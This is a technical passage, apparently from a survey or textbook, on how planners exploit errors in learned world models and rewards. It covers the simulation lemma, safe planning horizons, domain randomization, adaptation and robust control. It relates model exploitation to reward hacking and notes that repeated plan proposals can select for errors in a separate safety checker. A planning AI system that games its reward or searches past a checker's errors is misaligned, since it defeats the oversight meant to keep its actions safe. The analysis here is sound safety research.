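The usual measure of a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a planner can exploit the model, even though a more accurate model should be harder to exploit. In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the motion of five simulated systems, including a pole on a cart, a ball on a string that has to land in a cup, and a humanoid. They then had a planner use each network to control the system, and compared the results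 with planning in the true simulator.

One experiment varied how many steps ahead the networks learned to predict. Training on three to five steps led to the best planning. Training on longer sequences kept reducing the prediction error on recorded movements that the networks had not seen, but for the ball and a robotic finger, the planner earned less reward after training on the longest sequences.

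The planners also found physically impossible movements. In the ball-and-cup task, some plans relied on the ball passing through the top of the cup. With the humanoid, the planner found actions that the learned model predicted would make the body float in mid-air, and none of the learned models was good enough for the planner to control the humanoid. In the other four systems, the planner got only slightly less reward with learned models than with the true simulator, so a model can have exploitable errors and still be useful.

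The prediction error in these tests is an average over recorded movements. A planner searches for movements with a high predicted reward, and some of those with the highest may be missing from the recordings because they cannot happen.

Driving has a similar problem. In *SAFER* (2026), Qu, Huang and colleagues point out that recordings of competent drivers contain few failures. A planner that only considers what those drivers did can hardly improve on them. If it considers braking later or pulling out earlier, it has to rely on predictions about situations the recordings seldom cover, and it will favour the actions that the model overrates most. Correcting the model would require mostly data from crashes and near-crashes, which nobody can safely collect on public roads, so Qu and colleagues stage failures in simulation.

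Planners have exploited errors on physical robots too. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reviews robots that predicted the camera images their actions would produce, then used those predictions to plan how to push, grasp or fold objects. The robots could do many tasks with a single model, but their planners sometimes exploited inaccuracies in the model and the reward, which made performance inconsistent. The review does not separate the effects of model inaccuracies from those of reward inaccuracies.

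### How errors grow with the horizon

The longer a rollout lasts, the further it can drift from reality. In the braking example, the model placed the vehicle 0.5 m short of its true position after half a second and 2 m short after one second. The wrong friction value makes the predicted speed wrong, and the error in speed then adds to the error in position at every moment. A learned model may drift even faster, because a wrong prediction can take it into a state unlike anything in its training data.

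The standard result on how such errors affect value is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced. It compares the value of the same policy in two environments, such as the world and a model of it. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions:

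$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|T(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{T}(s' \mid s,a)\right|$$

If an action really leads to one state with probability 0.90 and to another with probability 0.10, a model that gives 0.91 and 0.09 has an error of 0.01 there. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them exactly, the lemma is

$$\left|J_M(\pi) - J_{\hat{M}}(\pi)\right| \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

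The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain where the square comes from. Let $E$ be the largest error in value from any starting state. Then

$$E \;\leq\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma E$$

The first term is the damage from one wrong step. The model misplaces at most $\delta$ of the probability, and each unit of misplaced probability can change the predicted future reward by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most an agent can ever collect. The second term carries forward the error in the value of the next state. Solving for $E$ gives the lemma. The horizon appears twice as a factor because both the damage from a single wrong step and the number of steps that can go wrong grow with it.

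Lobel and Parr also found that the original bound is far too large at long horizons. It lets the model misplace a fresh share $\delta$ of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. In fact, the share on which the model and the world still agree after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. Writing $H$ for the effective horizon, the tight bound is

$$B = H - \frac{H}{1+(H-1)\,\delta}$$

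The table compares the two bounds for a model error of 0.01:

| Effective horizon | Largest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 steps | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At short horizons, the error in the model's prediction grows with the square of the horizon. This no longer holds at long horizons, because the error cannot exceed the largest possible value. But an error of only 1% per step can still make the model's prediction for a 1,000-step horizon almost worthless.

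The tight bound describes the worst case. Lobel and Parr construct an example in which an agent stays in a rewarding state forever, but the model assigns a 1% chance at each step to falling permanently into a state with no reward. In many environments, errors partly cancel or the agent can recover from a wrong step, so the difference is much smaller.

The bound applies to a fixed policy. If the agent uses the model to choose its policy, its loss relative to the best policy can be up to twice the bound, because the model may underrate the best policy and overrate the one the agent chooses. With a 10-step horizon and a model error of 0.01, the agent can lose up to 1.65 out of a possible 10. An agent that replans often can correct its position, but each new plan still relies on the model's predictions.

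### When a wrong model reverses the ranking of policies

An error in value is harmless if the model still ranks every policy correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, therefore defines exploitation by ranking. A true transition model $T$ and a world model $\hat{T}$ are *exploitable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

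$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat{T}}(\pi') > J_{\hat{T}}(\pi)$$

A small error can do this in the braking example. Suppose the vehicle earns slightly more reward the later it brakes, because it saves time, but loses far more in a collision. As in the earlier case with no performance gap, the model's friction value is 0.7 and the true value is 0.6, so braking at 10 m is safe both in the model and in reality. But the model predicts that the vehicle can stop in 7.3 m, so it ranks braking at 8 m above braking at 10 m, and a planner that is free to choose its braking point will switch to 8 m. The vehicle actually needs 8.5 m to stop, so it collides at 2.4 m/s.

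The paper's main theorem is that a reversed pair exists whenever three conditions hold:

- The model and the world do not rank all the available policies identically.
- Neither of them gives every available policy the same value.
- The available policies include at least one policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities.

The last condition holds for an agent that can adjust its probabilities freely, as many learning agents can.

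The proof considers small adjustments to a policy. If some adjustment raises the policy's value in the world but lowers it in the model, a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies whose order in the model is the reverse of their order in the world. Avoiding every reversal would require that, everywhere, the same adjustments are improvements in both the world and the model. The two rankings of all policies would then be identical, which the first condition excludes. The rankings would match because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to all policies.

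Limiting the agent to good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best. It holds for policies that are almost deterministic, too. An agent that chooses from a finite list may avoid the problem. For example, a wrong model could correctly rank three fixed braking points. The paper leaves open when a model can differ from reality on a finite list without reversing the order of any pair, for instance by giving equal values to two policies whose real values differ.

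The definition resembles an earlier definition of *reward hacking*, in which a stand-in for the true reward ranks two policies in the wrong order. The researchers prove that every case of model exploitation can be turned into one of reward hacking. They keep the true environment and construct a false reward for whatever the wrongly preferred policy does more often than the other, so that the same policy scores higher under the false reward. The opposite conversion does not always work. If rewards depend only on the action and the policies ignore the state, a wrong reward can reverse a ranking, but a wrong transition model has no effect on it.

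This makes it harder to tell whether an agent has a wrong belief or a wrong goal by watching which of two policies it prefers. The two faults are still different, because the construction matches the agent's preference between only one pair of policies, and correcting the world model would fix the wrong belief but not the wrong goal.

### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

Many reversals are too small to matter. The same paper therefore introduces a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. A pair of models is *ε-exploitable* only if there are two policies that the world and the model rank in opposite orders, each by more than $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen if the effective horizon is at most

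$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound. If the two rankings disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction, the model's value for at least one of the policies must be off by more than $\varepsilon$. The *safe horizon* is the point at which the largest possible error, $B$, reaches $\varepsilon$.

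For a tolerance of 1, which is the most reward an agent can earn in one step, the formula reduces to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and an error of 0.001 gives about 33. Making the model ten times more accurate therefore lets the agent plan only about three times as far. A horizon of 100 steps requires an error of about 0.0001.

These limits are strict partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the total reward grows. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the largest possible value, the safe horizon is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and 112 for an error of 0.001. Which version makes sense depends on the harm. A proportionally larger loss of time may be acceptable on a longer trip, but a collision is no more acceptable on a long trip than on a short one.

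The formula is exact in the sense that for any longer horizon there is some environment and model with a reversal larger than the tolerance. A given agent planning beyond its safe horizon may not make such an error, and the main theorem does not establish whether a planner will find a reversed pair or how much it would lose. The researchers doubt that small, rare reversals will matter for safety.

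Both results also assume finite numbers of states and actions, whereas a robot's position and speed vary continuously. The measure $\delta$ also ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a simulator predicts with certainty that the vehicle will be at 4.1 m, when it is certain to be at 4.6 m, all of the model's probability is on the wrong state and $\delta$ is 1. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is then two steps, even though an error of half a metre may be harmless. Since $\delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, one badly wrong prediction shortens the safe horizon just as much if it is in a state the agent never visits. The formula is more useful for explaining how model error limits planning than for setting a real robot's horizon.

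### Measurements of harder search

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured how searching harder affects the result a planner actually achieves. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it.

The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 random variations on that policy's next 20 actions, scores them, and carries out the first action of their weighted average. Gentle search gives the variations similar weights, while hard search gives most of the weight to those with the highest scores.

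In most of the experiments, the planner predicted the results of its actions with the true simulator, so its world model was perfect. The faulty part was a learned reward. A neural network had inferred it from comparisons in which a person or a program judged which of two recorded movements was better. The table gives the true return, meaning the total true reward in an episode:

| Task and source of comparisons | Imitated policy, no planning | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
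|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, people | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, people | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

With the learned reward, harder search lowered the true return in every row. In the worst case, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs and the return was 76% below that of the planner's starting policy. The hopping robot did badly even with the true reward, because a 20-step plan was too short to include its later fall. But on another task, opening a window, search improved the result with every number of comparisons Bakshi and Bose tried.

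They also ran two tasks with a learned world model. When they used the true reward, hard search still beat the imitated policy, by 688 to 412 for running and 1,013 to 898 for the drawer. It did worse than with the true simulator, so the world model's errors lowered the return, but not enough to make planning counterproductive. When they used the learned reward, harder search again lowered the return. The study is therefore strong evidence that planners exploit a faulty reward, but only indirect evidence about faulty world models.

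The usual accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. The reward learned from one person's comparisons agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing, the highest of any, yet it led to the worst planning. That person could not choose between the two movements in 55 of the 300 pairs, and planning depended on ranking such close pairs correctly. Another learned reward was 88% accurate on the held-back comparisons, but its correlation with the true return was only 0.07 on the variations that the planner was considering. As with the prediction errors that Lutter and colleagues measured, accuracy on recorded behaviour was a poor guide to accuracy where the planner was searching.

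The most effective remedy was to collect comparisons of movements that the planner had produced. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 comparisons this way, the drawer score under hard search rose from 504 to 834. The safest remedy was to limit the strength of the search according to how well the learned reward ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. This kept 86–94% of the imitated policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks. But it mostly relied on a perfect judge to rank the pairs, which a real robot would not have. All the tasks were simulated, and most of the results came from only 10 runs.

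### Whether mistakes really have no adversary

A planner searches for the highest prediction, which can lead it to errors as surely as if it were looking for them. This can happen even though it doesn't know which predictions are false and isn't trying to get around safeguards. Planners therefore do not fit well with Google DeepMind's argument that ordinary safety engineering should deal with mistakes because they involve no adversary.

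Suppose a model falsely predicts an excellent result for one plan in 1,000. An engineer who tests plans at random will find the error about once in 1,000 tests. A planner that compares 1,000 independent plans for each decision has a 63% chance of including at least one such plan, and it will probably choose that plan because the model predicts an excellent result. An error that looks rare in testing can therefore determine most of the agent's actions.

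Bakshi and Bose prove a bound on how much a planner can overestimate its gain, which applies whether the error comes from the reward or the world model. If a planner picks the proposal it predicts will be best out of 256, it can overestimate its gain over the average proposal by as much as 16 standard deviations of the error. With independent, normally distributed errors, the expected overestimate is only about 2.8 standard deviations. The worst case requires the errors to be concentrated on the plan that the planner picks. Real errors can come closer to this than random ones do, because a model tends to be least reliable about unusual plans, and an intensive search produces many of those.

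A planner still differs from a human attacker in important ways. It exploits only errors that make a plan look better, so a model that underestimates friction makes the vehicle brake too early rather than too late. It also doesn't select for errors in a safeguard that its search doesn't use. If a separate system with its own sensors checks the vehicle's braking point, it will wrongly accept the planner's choice only if the two systems happen to share an error. That protection weakens if the planner keeps proposing new plans until one passes, because the search then selects for errors in the checker too.

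DeepMind's conclusion about ordinary engineering may therefore still be right, but the argument for it works only if engineers test the plans that the planner picks, at the search strength it will use in practice, instead of relying on the model's average accuracy over recorded or random behaviour. Making systems more capable helps if it means a more accurate world model, which lets an agent plan safely over a longer horizon, but a more powerful search through the same model can make the agent's decisions worse.

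## Does training in many varied simulations protect against a wrong model?

A policy trained in one simulator can come to depend on that simulator's errors. Engineers can reduce these errors by measuring the real robot. They can also train the policy in many varied simulators, so that it gains little from any one simulator's quirks. Many robotics projects do both.

### Fitting a simulator to the real robot

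*System identification* means estimating a simulator's parameters from measurements of the real system. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) describe a version for legged robots. They suspend the robot so that its legs swing freely, then move all its joints back and forth for 20 to 60 seconds at a gradually changing frequency. They replay the same commands in 4,096 simulations, each with different guesses for every joint's inertia, damping, friction and position offset, plus one delay shared by all the joints. A robot with 12 joints therefore has 49 parameters to estimate. An evolutionary search compares the simulated joint positions with the recorded ones and generates new guesses from the best ones until the two motions nearly match.

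Walking policies trained in the fitted simulators worked on three main robots and ten others, although the researchers did not vary the robots' own dynamics during training. They still varied the ground friction and pushed the simulated robots, because measuring a robot in mid-air gives no information about the ground it will walk on.

A single best-fitting simulator is unreliable, partly because different parameter values can produce the same recorded motion. Bjelonic and colleagues' model of a joint produces the same motion if the inertia, the damping and the strength of the controller are all multiplied by the same number, so the controller's settings have to be known beforehand. Similarly, if the driverless vehicle only ever brakes gently, at 2 m/s², it slows down identically on any road with a friction coefficient above about 0.2, and the recordings would be the same whether the coefficient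 was 0.3 or 0.7. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) presents a method for designing test movements that separate the effects of different parameters.

The right values also change over time. A battery's voltage drops under load, which weakens the motors, and parts wear out and heat up. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators rarely model batteries.

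Optimisation makes this fragility worse. If braking later earns more reward, training in a single simulator removes any safety margin that seems unnecessary at the fitted friction value. The planner did the same when it moved its braking point to 8 m.

### Training in many worlds

*Domain randomization* means training a policy in many simulations whose properties vary at random. It has four steps:

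1. Engineers choose which parameters to vary, such as friction, mass or lighting.
2. They set a range for each parameter, or more generally a probability distribution $p$ over all of them.
3. At the start of each training episode, the software draws a set of values $\xi$ from $p$ and builds a simulated world $M_\xi$ with them.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase its average return over these worlds.

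The objective is

$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J_{M_\xi}(\pi)\right].$$

This is different from finding the best policy for the average world, which would be

$$\pi_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_\pi \; J_{M_{\bar\xi}}(\pi), \qquad \bar\xi = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}[\xi].$$

Suppose the vehicle trains on friction values spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9 and cannot tell which value applies. It loses 1 point for every metre remaining when it starts braking, and 100 points for a collision. The average friction is 0.65, so the best policy for the average world brakes at 7.8 m. But that policy collides in the half of the worlds with lower friction, and loses 58 points on average across all worlds. The policy with the best average return brakes at 12.7 m, just early enough for a friction of 0.4, and never collides in training.

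A policy trained for the best average score can still fail disastrously in rare conditions. Suppose that 1 simulated road in 50 has a friction of 0.4 and the rest have 0.7. Braking at 12.7 m instead of 7.3 m lowers the score by 5.5 points on every road, while collisions on the slippery roads lower the average score across all roads by only 2 points. Training will therefore favour braking at 7.3 m, and the vehicle will collide on every slippery road. Some methods optimise for the worst simulated worlds instead, which avoids this but makes the policy more cautious.

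### From noisy simulators to a robot hand

Training in varied simulations is older than deep learning. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in a noisy simulator. The controllers transferred best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Jakobi later proposed randomly varying whatever a simulator could not reproduce accurately, so that a controller that relied on it would fail in simulation.

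*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) traces the modern method of training in varied simulations to Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 trained an object detector entirely on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. It located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. The next year, Peng and colleagues varied mass, friction, damping and delays in simulation, and their policy could control a real robot to push objects without further training. The same year, Tan and colleagues found that varying the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot, and that they first had to improve the simulated motors.

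OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) took the method much further. The researchers calibrated a simulated hand against the real one but matched the simulated cube only roughly. They then used an algorithm to set the range of each simulation parameter, which they called *automatic domain randomization*. Training begins in a single world with the calibrated values. From time to time, the algorithm sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and measures the policy's performance. It moves the edge outwards if the average result is good enough and inwards if it is too poor. The worlds therefore become more varied as the policy improves.

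The researchers tested each policy in ten trials on the real hand. A full scramble took 43 moves, counting both face turns and flips of the whole cube, and they treated it as equivalent to solving the cube.

| Training and sensing | Average moves completed | Half of the scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
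| Automatic ranges, months of training | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, using only cameras to sense the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

In the first three rows, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. The 20% in the third row is two successes in ten trials. The months of training also included more computing power and changes to the policy's network, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the wider ranges alone.

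A simpler task gives a fairer comparison. The hand had to turn a block to a series of target positions, up to 50 in a row. With equal training time, the policy trained with manually set ranges reached an average of 2.7 targets on the real robot, and the one trained with automatic ranges reached 13.3. In simulation the two were almost equal, at 42.5 and 40.5.

Hand-tuned ranges can also go out of date. A policy from an earlier project had averaged 18.8 targets on the real hand, but it averaged only 4.0 when the researchers reused it. They suspected that changes to the hardware and the simulation were the cause.

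The clearest benefit was in vision. Without randomization, the network that estimated the cube's orientation had an average error of 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With randomization, the error rose to 6.5° on simulated images but fell to 7.8° on real ones.

### When randomization should work

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, derived conditions under which a policy trained in many varied simulations must do well in reality. They assume that training draws from $M$ possible worlds with equal probability, that the real world is one of them, and that training finds the policy with the highest average return. They then ask how far this policy's return in the real world falls below that of the best policy for that world.

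Suppose some policy exists that never falls short of the best by more than $C$ in any of the worlds. The trained policy has the best average return, so its average shortfall is also at most $C$. A shortfall cannot be negative, so even if the real world accounts for all of it,

$$\text{shortfall in the real world} \;\leq\; M\,C.$$

The remaining task is to find a policy with a small $C$. Chen and colleagues construct one that uses its early experience to learn which world it is in and then acts accordingly. Let $H$ be the number of steps in the task, and $D$ a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Ignoring constant factors, the trained policy's shortfall is then at most

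$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

The bound on the total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the task's length, $H$. If a task is 100 times longer, the bound is about ten times larger in total and about a tenth as large per step. If the worlds are easy enough to tell apart, the bound grows even more slowly, with a power of the logarithm of $H$.

The result depends on the policy having memory. A policy that responds only to the current state cannot identify which world it is in, and in the worst case its shortfall per step never shrinks.

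The assumption behind $D$, that the agent can get from any state to any other, matters even more for safety. It is reasonable for a robot arm that can return to its starting position, but a crashed vehicle cannot return to its state before the crash. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the task, which is the fastest growth possible. Their guarantee therefore covers mistakes that an agent can recover from while it learns about its world and excludes irreversible harm.

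If parameters vary continuously, training will almost never draw the exact real world. The bound is then inversely proportional to the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If only 1 world in 1,000 is close enough, the bound is 100 times larger than if 1 in 10 is. A very wide range therefore gives a weak guarantee, even if it includes the true value.

### Measuring before randomizing

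The theory offers little guidance on how to choose the ranges of variation, and developers often choose them informally. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot trained with 920 lighting conditions and 957 surface textures. The robot's developers did not extensively tune the ranges. He and Xu report that language models can also propose ranges. A system called DrEureka did about as well with ranges proposed this way as with settings designed by people.

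Engineers can instead fit the distribution to recordings of the real system. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that chooses the distribution under which the recorded transitions would have been most likely:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[T_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\right]$$

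Each recording $i$ consists of a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and the next state $s'_i$, and $T_\xi$ is the transition model with parameters $\xi$. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the fitted distribution narrows to the true parameters as the number of recordings grows. With unlimited data, the method therefore produces a single simulator, as system identification does, but one that has the true parameters.

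The method can find the true parameters only if the recordings distinguish them from all others. Otherwise, Fickinger and colleagues show that it approaches the set of distributions that fit equally well, but they don't show which one it will reach. If a vehicle has recorded only gentle stops, a narrow range of friction values around 0.7 fits as well as one that includes 0.3, so the fitted range may leave out the slippery road. If no simulator in the family matches reality, the method settles on the closest fit to the recordings, which may still be wrong in ways that matter for the task.

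Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomization directly. Their task was to control a pendulum, and a second simulator with hidden parameters played the part of the real robot. The hidden mass was 2.0 and the hidden length 1.5, while an engineer without measurements would have assumed 1.0 for both. The table gives the average return on the hidden pendulum, where values closer to zero are better:

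| Measured runs | Worlds used in training | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed values only | −771 |
| 0 | Within 50% of the assumed values | −764 |
| 0 | Mass and length from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 10 | Fitted values only | −344 |
| 50 | Fitted values only | −337 |

The range in the second row stops at 1.5, so it excludes the true mass. The range in the third row includes both true values, but the result was not statistically significantly better. Rizvi and Tomar explain that a policy trained to cope with every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. Even after measurement, training on simulations that varied within 50% of the fitted values lowered the return by 165 to 198 points.

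After 50 measured runs, the fitted parameters still had an average error of 0.64, down from 1.12 at the start. A simulator can therefore be good enough for training even if its parameters are not exactly right.

This was an easy case for measurement, because only two numbers were unknown and the training simulator used the same equations as the hidden one. A real robot also has effects that no choice of mass and length can reproduce, such as delays and loose gears. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful on real robots, but they did not test this. They advise measuring what can be measured and randomizing over the remaining uncertainty.

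### Working out which world it is

A policy does better across a wide range of conditions if it can tell which conditions it is in. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed a widely used method called *rapid motor adaptation* (RMA) and tested it on a four-legged robot. Training has two stages, both in simulation.

In the first stage, the policy can use information that only a simulator can provide. A vector of 17 numbers describes the current conditions, including the load, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. One network compresses these into 8 numbers. The policy, a second network, chooses the robot's movements from those 8 numbers, the robot's current state and its previous action. The two networks learn together, so the 8 numbers come to represent the information about the conditions that is useful for walking.

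A real robot does not have those 17 numbers, so in the second stage another network learns to estimate the 8 numbers from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. If the robot commands a movement and its leg moves differently than expected, the difference contains information about the ground or the load. During this stage, the robot walks using the network's estimates even when they are poor, so the network also learns from stumbles. On the real robot, the estimate updates 10 times a second and the policy acts 100 times a second.

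Kumar and colleagues compared several policies in simulations with slightly wider ranges than in training and with conditions that could change at any moment:

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Plain randomization, no estimate | 62.4% |
| Given estimates of the 17 physical values | 56.5% |

Adaptation closed most of the gap between plain randomization and perfect knowledge of the physical values. Estimating those values directly worked worse than making no estimate, perhaps because several combinations of values can have the same effect on the robot's motion. A compressed estimate only has to contain enough information to choose the right movement.

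The real robot, with plastic covering its feet, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of attempts. It also walked down stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of attempts, although it had never encountered stairs in training.

Adaptation can also emerge without a separate network. The policy for OpenAI's robot hand had a memory, and the researchers argue that it learned to work out the cube's dynamics while handling it. The hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, which they attribute to the policy not having had enough time to work out those dynamics.

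Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, compared ways of learning such estimates, first on a simulated pendulum whose gravity, length and mass all varied. A policy without any estimate had an average return of −575, while one given the true values averaged −384. A policy using the best learned estimator averaged −382, so nearly all of the performance lost by training across a wide range of pendulums came from not knowing which one the policy was controlling.

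A real robot arm had more difficulty pushing a box to within 3 cm of a target, on three surfaces and with four differently loaded boxes. The researchers trained each type of policy three times and tested each trained policy with 60 pushes. One version of the task varied the mass and friction, and the other also varied the box's centre of mass.

| What the estimator learned to do | Mass and friction vary | Centre of mass varies too |
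|---|---|---|
| No estimator | 69% | 32% |
| Predict the true parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Help predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Help the policy earn more reward | 78% | 31% |

The paper concludes that policies with an estimate did better in every setting, but these success rates support only a weaker claim. When the centre of mass varied, two of the three kinds of estimator gave no real benefit. One of the three training runs behind the 31% figure had already failed in simulation. Even the best estimator failed in about half of the real pushes, compared with about a fifth in simulation.

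### What stays uncovered

Suppose the vehicle trained on friction values from 0.4 to 0.9 and then meets the original slippery road, where friction is 0.3. It starts braking 12.7 m from the obstacle but needs 17 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 5.0 m/s. The vehicle that assumed a friction of 0.7 and braked at 10 m hit it at 6.4 m/s. Randomization makes the collision less severe but doesn't prevent it, because the real friction is outside the training range. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees a range will include the real system.

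Automatically widening the parameter ranges would help if friction were one of the parameters being varied. But *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that this method cannot add a parameter that nobody chose. The method also widens a range according to what the policy can handle in simulation, which may have little to do with what the policy will meet in reality.

A margin for one error sometimes covers another by accident. If the vehicle brakes at 12.7 m on a road with a friction of 0.7, it has 5.5 m to spare, enough to absorb an unexpected half-second delay in the brakes, which adds 5 m. On a road with a friction of 0.4, it has nothing to spare, and the same delay causes a collision. This may help explain why OpenAI's robot hand could still turn the cube while wearing a rubber glove or with some of its fingers tied together, though its training included neither. The researchers did not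 measure how often the hand succeeded under these conditions.

Engineers can also add disturbances that don't represent any particular effect. OpenAI used random networks to disturb the simulated hand, hoping to cover effects the physics engine left out. According to Rizvi and Tomar, an earlier study by Valassakis and colleagues found that applying random forces during training could compete with online adaptation when the simulator was structurally wrong. Such disturbances make a policy less dependent on exact predictions, but they cannot prepare it for an effect that requires a completely different response.

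Making every range very wide can make a policy too conservative. Kumar and colleagues, who let friction go as low as 0.05 in training, describe their plain randomized policy as very conservative. A vehicle that had to be safe at that friction, without knowing the actual value, would need to start braking 102 m from the obstacle, even on a dry road. A conservative policy may be acceptable for a slow robot in an empty warehouse, but a vehicle that brakes for obstacles 102 m away creates new risks for the traffic behind it.

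Adaptation reduces this drawback, but it can make a wrong belief more dangerous. An adaptive vehicle that correctly infers a friction of 0.7 can safely wait to brake until it is 7.3 m from the obstacle. If it infers 0.7 when the friction is 0.3, it hits the obstacle at 7.6 m/s, much faster than a vehicle that always brakes at 12.7 m would. It can easily make this mistake if it has only braked gently, because its recent experience would be the same on both roads. Conditions can also change faster than the estimate. Kumar's robot uses half a second of history, in which time a vehicle at 10 m/s travels 5 m.

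Iannotta and colleagues saw a related problem in their pendulum tests. Estimators that used more past transitions usually did slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the policy having to act for longer before it had enough data. Early decisions in an episode may then rest on a faulty estimate, and in some tasks those decisions matter most.

The vehicle could test the road's grip by braking hard for a moment while it is still far away. A policy with memory can learn to do this, but only if testing improves its results in training. With friction from 0.4 to 0.9, the best such policy brakes hard at about 12.7 m and releases the brakes if the road has good grip. Testing earlier would not improve its results, because braking at 12.7 m is early enough in every world it has trained in. On a road with a friction of 0.3, the test comes more than 4 m too late.

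## Should an agent plan for the worst case its evidence allows?

A policy that does best on average over many simulated worlds can still fail in rare ones. An agent can instead choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all the worlds its evidence allows. Control engineers have taken this idea seriously since the late 1970s, after learning that an optimal controller may tolerate little model error.

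### An optimal controller with no safety margin

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator was a standard design of the time. Its two parts use the same model of the system. A filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a control law chooses the action that minimises the expected cost. If the model is right, no other controller achieves a lower expected cost.

Engineers describe a controller's tolerance for error partly by its *gain margin*, which is how much stronger or weaker the actuators can be than the model assumes before the system becomes unstable. A controller of this kind that can observe the full state is guaranteed to stay stable if the actuators are only half as strong as modelled, or many times stronger. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that no margin is guaranteed when the controller has to rely on the filter.

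The proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one actuator and one sensor. Let $q$ be the weight that the cost puts on errors rather than effort, and let $\sigma$ be the intensity of the random disturbances. The system becomes unstable if the real actuator is stronger than the modelled one by a fraction greater than

$$\frac{1}{\left(2+\sqrt{4+q}\right)\left(2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}\right)}.$$

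The controller fails if the actuator is 5.6% too strong when $q = \sigma = 1$, and if it is only 0.01% too strong when both are 10,000. This margin can be arbitrarily small, even though the controller is always optimal for its model.

Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each LQG controller, not that these controllers are always fragile. The paper also suggests designing the filter as though the system were noisier than it is, which makes the controller somewhat less optimal but more tolerant of modeling errors.

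### Planning against a set of models

A *robust Markov decision process* builds this tolerance into the objective. It replaces the single transition model with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, the collection of models that the planner treats as possible, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} \; J_T(\pi)$$

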